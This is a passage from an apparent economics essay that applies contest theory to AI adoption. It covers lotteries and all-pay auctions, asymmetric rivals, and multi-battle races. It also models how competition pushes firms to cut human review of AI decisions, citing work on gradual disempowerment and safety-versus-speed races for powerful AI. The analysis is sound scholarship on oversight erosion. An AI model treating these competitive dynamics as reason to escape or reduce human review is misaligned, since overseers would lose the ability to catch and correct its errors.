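A firm that has not adopted fares even worse against two adopters than against one. Two adopters, each with a unit cost of 1, exert a total effort of 50. The non-adopter's first unit of effort would add 2 to its expected winnings but cost 4, so it drops out and earns nothing.

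#### Adoption before an all-pay auction

Münster (2006), in *Contests with Investment*, analysed this kind of investment in a game where players first invest to reduce their cost of bidding and then compete in an all-pay auction. With our numbers, two equally equipped firms expect no profit from the auction, whether both have adopted or neither has. A lone adopter expects 0.75V. If its rival also adopts, the rival pays the fee and still expects nothing from the auction. So at any positive fee, the firms can't both be certain to adopt, whereas at r = 1 both adopt whenever the fee is below 0.21V.

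The number of rivals also has a less predictable effect when they can invest before the contest. Fu and Lu (2009), in *Contest with pre-contest investment*, found that both investment and effort may then rise or fall as more contestants join, whereas without prior investment each contestant's effort always falls.

### When extra effort stops getting more expensive

The analysis so far assumes that each unit of effort costs the same as the one before. Human effort tends to get more expensive as a firm uses more of it, because staff work overtime, tire and make mistakes. AI may remove much of this increase, since the hundredth draft costs about as much to generate as the first. Removing it does affect how much of the prize the rivals spend.

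Suppose an effort of x costs cxᵏ, where k is greater than 1. At k = 2, doubling effort quadruples its cost. If sᵢ is again the money spent, then xᵢ = (sᵢ/c)^(1/k), and Tullock's rule becomes

pᵢ = sᵢ^(r/k) / (s₁^(r/k) + s₂^(r/k) + … + sₙ^(r/k))

As before, c cancels, but k remains. The rivals spend as much as they would in a contest with constant unit costs and a decisiveness of r/k. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) makes the same substitution for two players with unequal costs who compete in several battles. The substitution leaves every player's chances of winning, costs and expected payoff unchanged.

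At r = 1 and k = 2, the effective decisiveness is 0.5. Two firms competing for 100 then spend 12.5 each and keep 37.5. If AI makes the cost of each unit constant, k falls to 1 and the effective decisiveness rises to 1. The firms then spend 25 each and keep 25, so the dissipation rate doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

When AI supplies effort at a fixed price per unit, lowering that price does not change either firm's profit. With staff, x units of effort cost x², and each firm spends 12.5 on about 3.5 units. With AI at 0.1 a unit, each spends 25 on 250 units, which is about seventy times the effort, and earns a third less. Profits were higher with staff because each extra unit of human effort cost more than the last, which stopped either firm from making much more effort than the other.

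Real costs won't follow an exact power of effort. For other cost curves, Dickson and colleagues showed that at r = 1, if rivals value each dollar of winnings equally, the dissipation rate is (n − 1)/n divided by the elasticity of cost. This elasticity is the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 percent, measured at the level of effort where the firms stop. Two firms that generate drafts with AI but have people read every one would still face some rising costs, so they would keep more of the prize than if nobody read the drafts.

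### Rivals who stay unequal

A firm may keep its cost advantage for years if it built its own system or has data that its rival cannot get. In the lottery at r = 1, firms with unit costs of 1 and 4 each spend 16 on a prize of 100, for a total of 32, compared with 50 when their costs are equal. The weaker firm spends less because each unit is expensive and it is at a large disadvantage, while the stronger firm can spend less because it faces little opposition.

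This effect is larger in an all-pay auction. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) converts differences in cost into differences in the value of the prize. A firm that pays 4 per unit of effort to compete for a prize worth 100 behaves like one that pays 1 per unit for a prize worth 25, because dividing all its payoffs by 4 does not change which choice is best.

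The weaker firm will never make more than 25 units of effort, because 25 units would cost it the whole prize. The stronger firm pays only 1 per unit, so it can guarantee a win and a profit of almost 75 by making slightly more than 25 units. In equilibrium, its expected profit is 75. It chooses its effort at random between 0 and 25 units, with every amount equally likely, and spends 12.5 on average.

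The weaker firm gives up three quarters of the time. The rest of the time, it also picks an effort between 0 and 25, which costs it 50 on average, so its spending over all cases averages 12.5. It wins one time in eight, and its expected profit is zero. The two firms together spend 25 on average.

| Cost gap | Total spending, lottery (r = 1) | Total spending, all-pay auction | Weaker side's chance, lottery | Weaker side's chance, all-pay auction |
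|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% of V | 100% of V | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 17% | 10% | 9% | 5% |

Equal rivals spend twice as much in the all-pay auction as in the lottery, but when one rival's costs are four times the other's, they spend less in the auction. In *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, Fang (2002) compared the two contests for rivals who value the prize differently. Mealem and Nitzan report in *Contest effort* that the lottery draws more effort once one rival values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as much as the other. The same threshold applies to spending when the gap is in costs. In a lottery, even a small effort gives the weaker side some chance, so it has less reason to give up.

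When rivals are unequal, making a contest more decisive by raising r does not always increase spending. At a cost gap of 4 to 1, total spending is 22 percent of the prize when r is 0.5 and 32 percent when r is 1. When r reaches 2, one equilibrium has total spending of 25 percent, the same as in the all-pay auction. Automated scoring that raises r will make two similar bidders spend more, but a weak bidder facing a strong one may stop trying.

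*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) explains why few groups actively lobby for political favours, and why they spend so little relative to what the favours are worth, by inequality in how much groups value them. Those who value a favour less stay out, and the others then have less reason to spend. Dickson and colleagues explain the Tullock paradox differently, and both explanations could be partly right.

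Adding weak rivals doesn't change average total spending in the all-pay auction. If one adopter faces five firms that each pay 4 a unit, it still expects to gain 75 and they still expect to gain nothing, so total spending averages 25, as before. Baye and colleagues found many equilibria in this case, which differ in how many of the weaker firms take part.

#### When rivals are unsure of each other's strength

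These calculations assume that each firm knows exactly how strong the other is. In Kirkegaard (2010), *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, each of two contestants knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. If they start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more on average. This happens with any amount of uncertainty, however small. When the gap is very large, the weaker contestant gives up, as before.

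Firms seldom know how well a rival's AI system works, so Kirkegaard's version probably fits them better. A small advantage might then intensify competition, while a large and obvious one would discourage the firm without it.

#### When AI closes the gap

AI could also remove an existing inequality. Suppose the firms' costs of 1 and 4 reflect the skill of their teams, and AI lets either team produce effort at a cost of 1. Even if the AI system is free, the firms' combined profit falls. In the lottery, the stronger firm's profit falls from 64 to 25, the weaker firm's rises from 4 to 25, and their total spending rises from 32 to 50. In an all-pay auction, total spending rises from 25 to 100, and the stronger firm loses its entire expected profit of 75.

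In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model a related effect in hiring tests and other contests. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which skilled people do better, and mechanistic work, which follows explicit rules and which AI makes more productive. When AI is good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic work. A good result then takes a skilled contestant as much effort as an unskilled one, so the results no longer show who is skilled.

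The model was tested on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. A language model counted the techniques in each script. In the regressions, stronger contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. The competitions took place before ChatGPT was released, so the data support the model's account of a world with weak AI but do not test its prediction about strong AI. The model also assumes that AI improves only mechanistic work. If AI also made skilled people's creative work more productive, the gap between strong and weak contestants might persist or even widen.

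### Contests with several battles

Firms often compete for a market through a series of products or contracts, and one firm can get ahead before the contest ends. Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to whoever wins two of three battles. Each battle is a lottery with r equal to 1, and each unit of effort costs 1.

If each firm wins one of the first two battles, the third is an ordinary contest for 100. Each spends 25 on it and expects to keep 25. In the second battle, the firm that won the first gets 100 if it wins again and expects 25 if it loses, so the battle is worth 75 to it. The other firm expects 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so the battle is worth only 25 to it. The leader spends about 14 and the other firm about 5, and the leader wins three times in four.

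Two firms that started equal are now unequal because one won a battle that either could have won. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Over the whole contest, the firms spend about 64 on average, which is more than the 50 they would spend on a single battle but well below the value of the prize.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, proved that total expected spending stays below the prize in every contest of this kind that can end after a finite number of battles. Their upper limit is

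(1 − φ(1)ᴸ) · V

where L is the smallest number of battles that can decide the contest, and φ(1) is the share of the stake that each of two equal rivals expects to keep from a single battle. Under Tullock's rule, φ(1) is 1/2 − r/4, or one quarter when r is 1. For a best-of-three contest, L is 2 and the limit is 93.75 percent of the prize. For a best-of-seven contest, L is 4 and the limit is about 99.6 percent. Actual spending can be much lower, as the 64 percent in our example shows.

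The limit comes from what the rivals keep at each battle. Before any battle, their combined expected payoff is at least φ(1) times what it will be afterwards, whoever wins. When the contest ends, their combined payoff is V, because one of them has the prize. The shortest route to the end takes L battles, so working backwards along it shows that their combined expected payoff at the start is at least φ(1)ᴸV. They therefore expect to spend at most the rest of the prize.

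The proof assumes two risk-neutral players who value the prize equally and see the result of each battle before the next begins. Under Tullock's rule, it also requires r to be at most 1. This condition matters because two equal rivals in an all-pay auction expect to keep nothing from a battle, so the argument would guarantee them no protection. Deng and colleagues expect the main ideas to carry over to more than two players but leave a full analysis for later work.

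#### How secure a lead is

As L grows, the limit approaches the full prize. Whether spending also approaches the full prize depends on whether a firm can hold on to its lead. In a tug-of-war, a firm wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. Deng and colleagues proved that total spending stays below a fixed share of the prize, less than one, however large the required lead is. A firm that falls far enough behind practically gives up, even if the end is still a long way off. The same happens in other contests where the number of past wins matters but not their order, such as a best-of-seven series.

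Firms spend more in total when a single loss wipes out a lead. Suppose a firm must win two battles in a row to take the prize of 100. A firm that has lost the first battle can take the lead by winning the second, whereas in the best-of-three it would only draw level. It therefore spends about 11 on the second battle instead of 5, and the leader spends about 21 instead of 14. Average total spending rises from 64 to 68. Deng and colleagues showed that total spending approaches the full prize as the required number of consecutive wins increases.

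They apply this idea to technology markets in a model with an incumbent firm and a challenger. In each round, technology or customers' tastes may change, which gives the challenger an opportunity to take over. The odds favour the incumbent each time, but only the firm in front after the last round gets the prize. With many rounds and a large enough advantage for the incumbent, total spending again approaches the full value of the prize. The challenger keeps trying because another opportunity will come, and the incumbent fights hard because losing its position would be so costly.

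Nokia led in mobile phones until smartphones changed what customers wanted and let other firms compete again. New generations of AI models could have the same effect if each gives firms that have fallen behind a chance to catch up. Rivals would then keep spending for as long as the improvements continued. But if an early adopter could make its lead last, for example by collecting data that later entrants could not get, its rivals would give up sooner and total spending would be lower.

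## Cutting human review as a way of bidding

When a firm cuts human review to get ahead, the cost of its bid is the expected damage from missed mistakes minus the wages it saves.

Suppose two firms compete for customers worth a total profit of 100, and each firm's AI system drafts 200 quotations. Six of the 200 contain a serious mistake that a reviewer would catch, and each mistake costs the firm 10. Checking all 200 costs 10 in wages. A firm that checks none saves that 10 but expects to lose 60 to mistakes, which leaves it 50 worse off. But it answers customers sooner, and it can answer more of them because it doesn't need a reviewer for each quotation.

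The firm doesn't get this 50 back if the customers choose its rival. If checking cost more than the mistakes it prevents, the firm would stop checking even without a rival, so competition affects the decision only when checking costs less than those mistakes.

### The pressure to replace people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition will push people out of decisions throughout the economy and government, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone. They write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about matters such as investment and supply chains, so a company that keeps strict human oversight would fall behind companies that hand over control, perhaps until it could no longer compete. States would face the same pressure in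 defence and regulation.

They also argue that the change would be hard to reverse. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it needs, so fewer people will be able to review the work later. The work may also become too fast and complex for people to oversee, and any remaining review would then catch little. Their larger worry is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and would stop serving them once that dependence ended.

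*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower claim about review needs a weaker assumption, since even a moderately reliable system saves time if nobody checks it. For the claim to hold, the firm must still gain more from the time saved than it loses from the errors, and a small model can show when it does.

### How much review the firms give up

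Let a be the share of its decisions that a firm leaves unreviewed, between 0 and 1, and let L be its expected loss if it reviews none of them. The firm's loss is then La. If a is the only thing that affects the chances of winning, it takes the place of effort in Tullock's rule, and L takes the place of the unit cost c. The equilibrium formula becomes

a = r(n − 1)V / (n²L)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table applies this to two firms with a prize of 100 and r equal to 1.

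| Loss without any review (L) | Share unreviewed (a) | Expected loss per firm | Dissipation rate | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 25 | 100% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 20% | 40 |

In the first three rows, the AI system becomes four times as reliable, but the firms gain nothing, as with any cost reduction that both receive. They respond to each improvement by reviewing less. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that states racing to deploy a risky technology respond similarly. When the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the danger by less than expected, or increases it, because the states take more risks.

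When L is below 25, both firms leave all their decisions unreviewed. At an L of 20, the formula gives 125 percent, but the unreviewed share can't exceed 100 percent, so each firm loses 20 instead of 25. The firms keep the full gain from any further improvement in reliability, because they have no review left to give up. They would still do better if both reviewed everything, since each would then expect 50.

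The ceiling also limits losses in very decisive contests. When L is 50, raising r from 1 to 2 makes both firms drop review completely and reduces their expected profit to zero. When L is 20, both firms already drop review at r = 1, so raising r changes nothing. Even in an all-pay auction, the two firms together would still lose only 40.

### Competing by other means

At an L of 20, another unit of effort would still be worth 25 to each firm when both are at the ceiling, so they have a reason to look for another way to get ahead, such as using more computing power.

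In *Additive multi-effort contests*, Hausken (2020) analysed two players who can each use several kinds of effort. The impacts of each player's efforts are added together, and the totals enter a ratio rule like Tullock's. If each kind of effort has a constant or increasing effect per unit, a player uses only the most cost-effective one. In *Additive multi-effort contests with multiple investment opportunities*, Hausken (2020) adds that when the effects are constant, two equally cost-effective players together spend half the prize's value, however many less cost-effective kinds of effort they have.

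Efforts in Hausken's model have no upper limit, but one is easy to add. Let C be the cost of the computing power that would help a firm as much as dropping all review. In the table, L stays at 20 and each firm can choose any mix of buying computing power and cutting review.

| Cost of equivalent computing power (C) | Share unreviewed | Spending on computing power per firm | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
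| 40 | 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 22 | 100% | 3 | 46% |
| 10 | 0% | 25 | 50% |

When computing power is expensive, the firms stop at the ceiling. At a C of 22, they drop all review and buy a little computing power. At a C of 10, they restore all review because computing power is the cheaper way to compete. On these assumptions, cheaper computing power preserves human review but leaves the firms with less profit.

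If each further cut in review helps a firm less, the firm will combine such cuts with other kinds of effort. The first quotations that a firm stops checking are probably routine ones, where review causes delay and catches few mistakes. In Hausken's formulas, two players competing for a prize of 10 at unit costs of 1 together spend half the prize's value if their only effort has a constant effect. Adding a second effort, whose impact grows with its square root, lowers their total spending to 45 percent of the prize. Each player uses a little of the second effort, because small amounts have a large effect, and cuts back on the first.

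These results require that one kind of effort can replace another. Computing power and autonomy may instead be complements, since a system that drafts twice as fast helps little if every draft waits for the same reviewer. Hausken contrasts his model with one by Arbatskaya and Mialon, in which efforts are multiplied together and a player needs all of them to win. In such a contest, adding kinds of effort tends to increase dissipation when the players are evenly matched.

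Suppose a firm's strength is its unreviewed share multiplied by its computing power, with r equal to 1. At an L of 20, each firm drops all review and spends 25 on computing power, and together they use up 90 percent of the prize. At an L of 50, they leave half of their decisions unreviewed and use up the whole prize. In this case, cheaper computing power doesn't lead firms to review more decisions.

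### Harm that falls on outsiders

So far, each firm has paid for all of its own errors. Let H be the total expected harm from a firm that reviews nothing, and let s be the share of that harm that the firm bears, so that L = sH. Below the ceiling, the total harm from all n firms is nHa. Substituting the formula for a gives

total harm = r(n − 1)V / (ns)

The table uses two firms, a prize of 100, r equal to 1 and an H of 200.

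| Share of harm the firm bears (s) | Share unreviewed | Total harm | Paid by the two firms | Paid by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 1/8 | 100% | 400 | 50 | 350 |

When each firm bears a quarter of the harm it causes, the total harm is twice the prize. Counting only the costs the firms bear, the dissipation rate is 50 percent and each firm's expected profit is 25 in every row. Outsiders, who had no chance of winning the prize, bear the rest of the harm.

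Below the ceiling, total harm doesn't depend on H, the harmfulness of errors. If errors become twice as harmful, firms leave half as many decisions unreviewed, and the total stays the same. The share of the harm that firms bear matters much more, so liability rules could make a large difference.

The share of the harm that the firm bears depends on who gets hurt. Customers who notice mistakes can leave or demand a lower price, so the firm bears some of the harm. People who never dealt with the firm, such as strangers whose records it leaks, can't do either. A firm with few assets also bears a smaller share of a very large loss, because it can go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

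An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates how far the two sides' costs can differ. Reviewers checked drafted briefs for wrong figures. When told that the drafter's error rate was 3 percent, although it was really 30 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review. The misled reviewers saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let a wrong figure reach the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. At 600 minutes per wrong figure, the average loss was 135 minutes per brief. A reviewer who bore less than about 16 percent of that loss (21 divided by 135) would still gain by checking less. The experimenters set these costs in the reviewers' prompt and did not measure them in a real office, so the ratio is only an illustration.

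### Races that trade safety for performance

In the small model, a firm bears the losses from its errors whether or not it wins. In a race to build a dangerous technology, the main danger may instead come from what the winner builds.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

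If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the level of safety, because success only counts if the AI works. But the team also loses ε in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when

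safety = μ / (en)

with a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2.

In the small model, by contrast, a firm with more rivals reviews more. At an L of 50, each firm leaves 50 percent of its decisions unreviewed when there are two firms and 32 percent when there are five. The models differ because a team in Armstrong and colleagues' race suffers from its own shortcuts only if it wins, which happens less often when it has many rivals. Total danger usually rises with the number of rivals in both models. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race, each firm is less safe when there are more firms.

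#### Decisiveness

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states competing over a military technology. In their model, the decisiveness of the race determines how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. That chance depends on the difference in performance, so their measure of decisiveness is not on the same scale as r. They proved that greater decisiveness increases the risk of disaster, unless that risk is zero, when each state knows only its own capabilities or knows neither side's. When capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in an extremely indecisive one.

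They see this pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent much more on the bomb and became more secretive. The war also intensified over those years, so the example is consistent with the model but is a weak test of it.

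#### Relative position

The firms in the small model are equals, but one state in a technology race may be far ahead of another. When both states know the gap and the better performer always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity, so both states become safer as the gap widens. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5 and the laggard only 0.05.

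Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion for bitter rivals. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners for a chance to get ahead. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because the laggard no longer needs to gamble. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up.

A laggard in an ordinary contest gives up because it would probably lose whatever it spent. But a state that takes a risk with a dangerous technology may have little to lose if it sees its rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. Closing the gap between rivals could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile they are.

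#### Information

A race can become riskier when the teams know more. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for two teams with the maximum enmity of 1. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
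| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Two strong teams may also cut safety to beat each other if capabilities are public and they discover that they are nearly equal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this result depends on decisiveness. If luck plays a large part, a close race gives both states less reason to cut corners, and public information becomes safer than private information. In one of their examples, the safer option changes when their measure of decisiveness is 6. They also describe how secrecy can create a race. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed them. The United States built quickly to catch up, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's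 4.

Secrecy has another disadvantage when rivals could agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The races above leave this out because each state chooses its level of safety only once.

#### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a multi-round race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

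The small model predicts fewer unsafe choices when the private risk is higher. The researchers had registered a similar prediction in advance, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In the fullest statistical models, a participant had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just done so. Participants who were behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. If later studies confirm them, firms may cut review partly because a rival has done so, even when the likely cost of errors gives them good reason not to.

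### How much review slows the work

The small model exaggerates the penalty for keeping review. Under Tullock's rule, a firm that reviews everything has no chance against a rival that leaves even one decision unreviewed. More realistically, a firm with full review has a strength of 1, and leaving a share a of its decisions unreviewed raises this to 1 + ga. The number g is the proportional gain from dropping all review. For two equal firms with r equal to 1, the equilibrium becomes

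a = V/(4L) − 1/g

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With a prize of 100 and an L of 50, both firms keep full review unless dropping it would more than triple their strength. At an L of 20, they start to cut review once dropping all of it would raise their strength by more than 80 percent. If it would double their strength, they leave a quarter of their decisions unreviewed. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore strong where review holds a firm back a great deal and errors are cheap, and may be absent elsewhere.

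The best evidence on the delay comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed per month.

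Output per active developer doubled, from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. The company's total changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI review expanded from about 19 to 84 percent of changes.

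Human review slowed changes down. After the announcement, changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision than the other changes, which suggests that they mostly waited for reviewers' attention. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak, up from about 63 earlier. This later fell to about 73 hours. The company sped up overall by having more changes bypass the queue for human review.

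This fits the version of the model in which computing power and autonomy need each other. Once AI made writing code faster, human review became the bottleneck, and the company reduced it. But the company was responding to an internal target, and He and colleagues did not measure whether it won customers from its rivals. The company also replaced much of its human review with AI review, so L in the model should include only the errors that a person would catch and the AI reviewer would miss.

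That loss looks small so far. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

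Other evidence suggests that the gain from dropping review could be large for some tasks. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used AI to draft a 90-page document in 20 minutes. The whole job took two days, nearly all of it spent finishing and checking the draft, compared with two weeks without AI. But these figures also suggest that a firm could keep its reviewers and still beat a rival that does not use AI.

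### When review helps a firm win

Unchecked work can also lose a firm the contest. A buyer may reject a bid with an obvious mistake, and a firm that underprices a contract by accident may regret winning it. In such cases, g is small or negative, and the firm has no competitive reason to cut review.

Academic conferences are an example, because authors compete for a limited number of places. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two conferences in which an AI tool from Google checked papers. About 35 percent of theory authors said it found gaps that would take more than an hour to fix, and 87 percent of participants said it made their papers clearer. These figures are self-reported, and the papers were checked by AI rather than by people. Still, an author who skipped the check to save time could have submitted a weaker paper than one who used it.

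A firm may not know whether its own review is worth keeping. *Counting the Bandages* proposes that a firm stop reviewing a kind of task only after checking about 3/q outputs and finding no errors, where q is the highest error rate it can accept. If that rate is 1 percent, the firm would have to check about 300 outputs. A firm in a hurry may skip this test too, especially if its rival has already stopped reviewing.

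When accuracy wins customers, review is a form of competitive effort, and rivals may do too much of it. If two firms each add a second reviewer, their chances of winning a customer stay the same and both pay more in wages, but their customers get quotations with fewer mistakes.

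## Competing through an agent

A firm that stops reviewing its AI system's decisions has handed part of the contest to an agent. People delegated contests long before AI, for example by hiring lawyers, and economists have studied how delegation changes what rivals spend. They call the party that wants the prize the principal and the party that competes on its behalf the agent.

Suppose two heirs go to court over an estate worth 100, and their chances follow Tullock's rule with r equal to 1. If they argue their own cases, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. Now suppose each hires a lawyer, who bears the cost of the work and receives a third of the estate after a win and nothing after a loss. Since the lawyers are competing for only 33.3, each spends 8.3. Each heir still wins half the time and keeps two thirds of the estate after a win, for an expected profit of 33.3. Each lawyer expects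 to earn 8.3 after costs, and total spending falls from 50 to 16.7.

The heirs would choose this share themselves. In *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, Baik and Kim (2014) let each principal set its agent's share and found that equal rivals both offer a third. An heir who does so expects 33.3. If one heir offers 40 percent instead, the lawyer works harder and wins 54.5 percent of the time, but the heir keeps only 60 after a win and expects 32.7. An heir who offers 25 percent expects 32.1.

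### Why hidden effort helps

The heirs save money only because they cannot control how hard their lawyers work. If they could verify their lawyers' effort, each heir would pay for the work directly and order 25 worth of it, and total spending would return to 50. Economists call this lack of control moral hazard, and it usually hurts the principal. *In Defense of Lawyers* (Wärneryd, 2000) showed that it can help both principals in a two-player contest. Both would prefer a rule that forced them to use agents whose effort they could not observe, and secret changes to the contracts would not undo the benefit.

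Both heirs gain because both lawyers hold back, not because either heir outmanoeuvres the other. An heir who could announce their spending first would still choose to spend 25.

The rule has to be compulsory because each heir does better without a lawyer, whatever the other does. The table shows an heir's expected payoff when each side can see whether the other has hired a lawyer and on what terms. The last column assumes that one unit of a lawyer's effort counts as much as three units of an heir's.

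| This heir | The other heir | Lawyers as effective as heirs | Lawyers three times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Acts alone | 25 | 25 |
| Hires | Acts alone | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| Acts alone | Hires | 50 | 25 |
| Hires | Hires | 33.3 | 33.3 |

When lawyers are no more effective than heirs, the heirs face a prisoner's dilemma in which both act alone and get 25 each, although each would get 33.3 if both hired. *Information Acquisition in Rent-seeking Contests with a Common Value* (Tsai and Sung, 2023) describes Wärneryd's result the same way. When lawyers are three times as effective as heirs, each heir hires one. In this example, hiring is better whatever the rival does once a lawyer is more than twice as effective as an heir.

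Baik and Kim introduced delegation to contest theory in a 1997 paper, where the main motive for hiring an agent was the agent's ability. Baik summarises the paper's results in *Equilibrium contingent compensation in contests with delegation*. Total effort is lower than in a contest without agents if both sides hire an agent, or if only the side that values the prize more does. It is higher if only the side that values the prize less hires one. The 1997 model took the agents' contracts as given, whereas the heirs in the table choose their agents' contracts.

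Agents may also know more than their principals. In Tsai and Sung's model, the agents know whether the prize is large or small, and the principals can find out only by paying for an investigation. Society would be best off if both principals delegated, but they never both do so in equilibrium. In *Delegation with multiple instruments in a rent-seeking contest*, agents can use methods that their principals cannot. One side, both sides or neither may then hire an agent, and a larger prize does not always make hiring more likely.

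#### Unequal stakes and hidden contracts

When two heirs hire lawyers to contest an estate worth 200 to one and 100 to the other, the heir with less at stake has to offer a larger share to motivate a lawyer. Under Baik and Kim's 2014 formulas, the heir with more at stake offers 27 percent and the other offers 40 percent when neither can see the other's contract. Once one side values the prize more than five times as much as the other, the side that values it less promises its agent over half.

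The heir with more at stake wins 57 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if both heirs had argued their own cases. Total spending is 23.1 instead of 66.7. It would fall to 22.6 if both contracts were public, because the two lawyers' stakes would be further apart. Equal rivals spend the same whether their contracts are public or not.

These calculations assume that an equilibrium in contracts exists. It may not exist when agents have private information, because a small change in one principal's contract can change which contracts lead the other principal's agent to report honestly. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, Roberson (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium exists in a contest with one agent on each side. One condition is that each additional unit of output increases an agent's share of the prize by less than the previous unit did, which excludes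 all-pay auctions.

#### Agents in an all-pay auction

Equal rivals in an all-pay auction expect zero net gain, so they have more to gain from restraint. If two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each can hire an agent who pays for the bid and receives half the prize if the bid wins. The agents then bid randomly between 0 and 50, spending 25 each on average. Total expected spending falls from 100 to 50, and each principal expects to gain 25 instead of zero.

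Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd (2004), in *Delegation in first-price all-pay auctions*, studied principals who choose their agents' incentives themselves. Both principals hire agents, give them incentives to bid differently from how the principals would like to bid, and end up better off. Unlike in the example, the two contracts differ even when the principals are identical.

Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups*, also find that delegation can reduce the resources spent on a contest. Real contestants may exert more effort than these models predict. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) reports an experiment in which effort exceeded the equilibrium level. The excess was largest when a rival's effort was so high that the best response was to exert almost no effort.

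### An agent that takes no share

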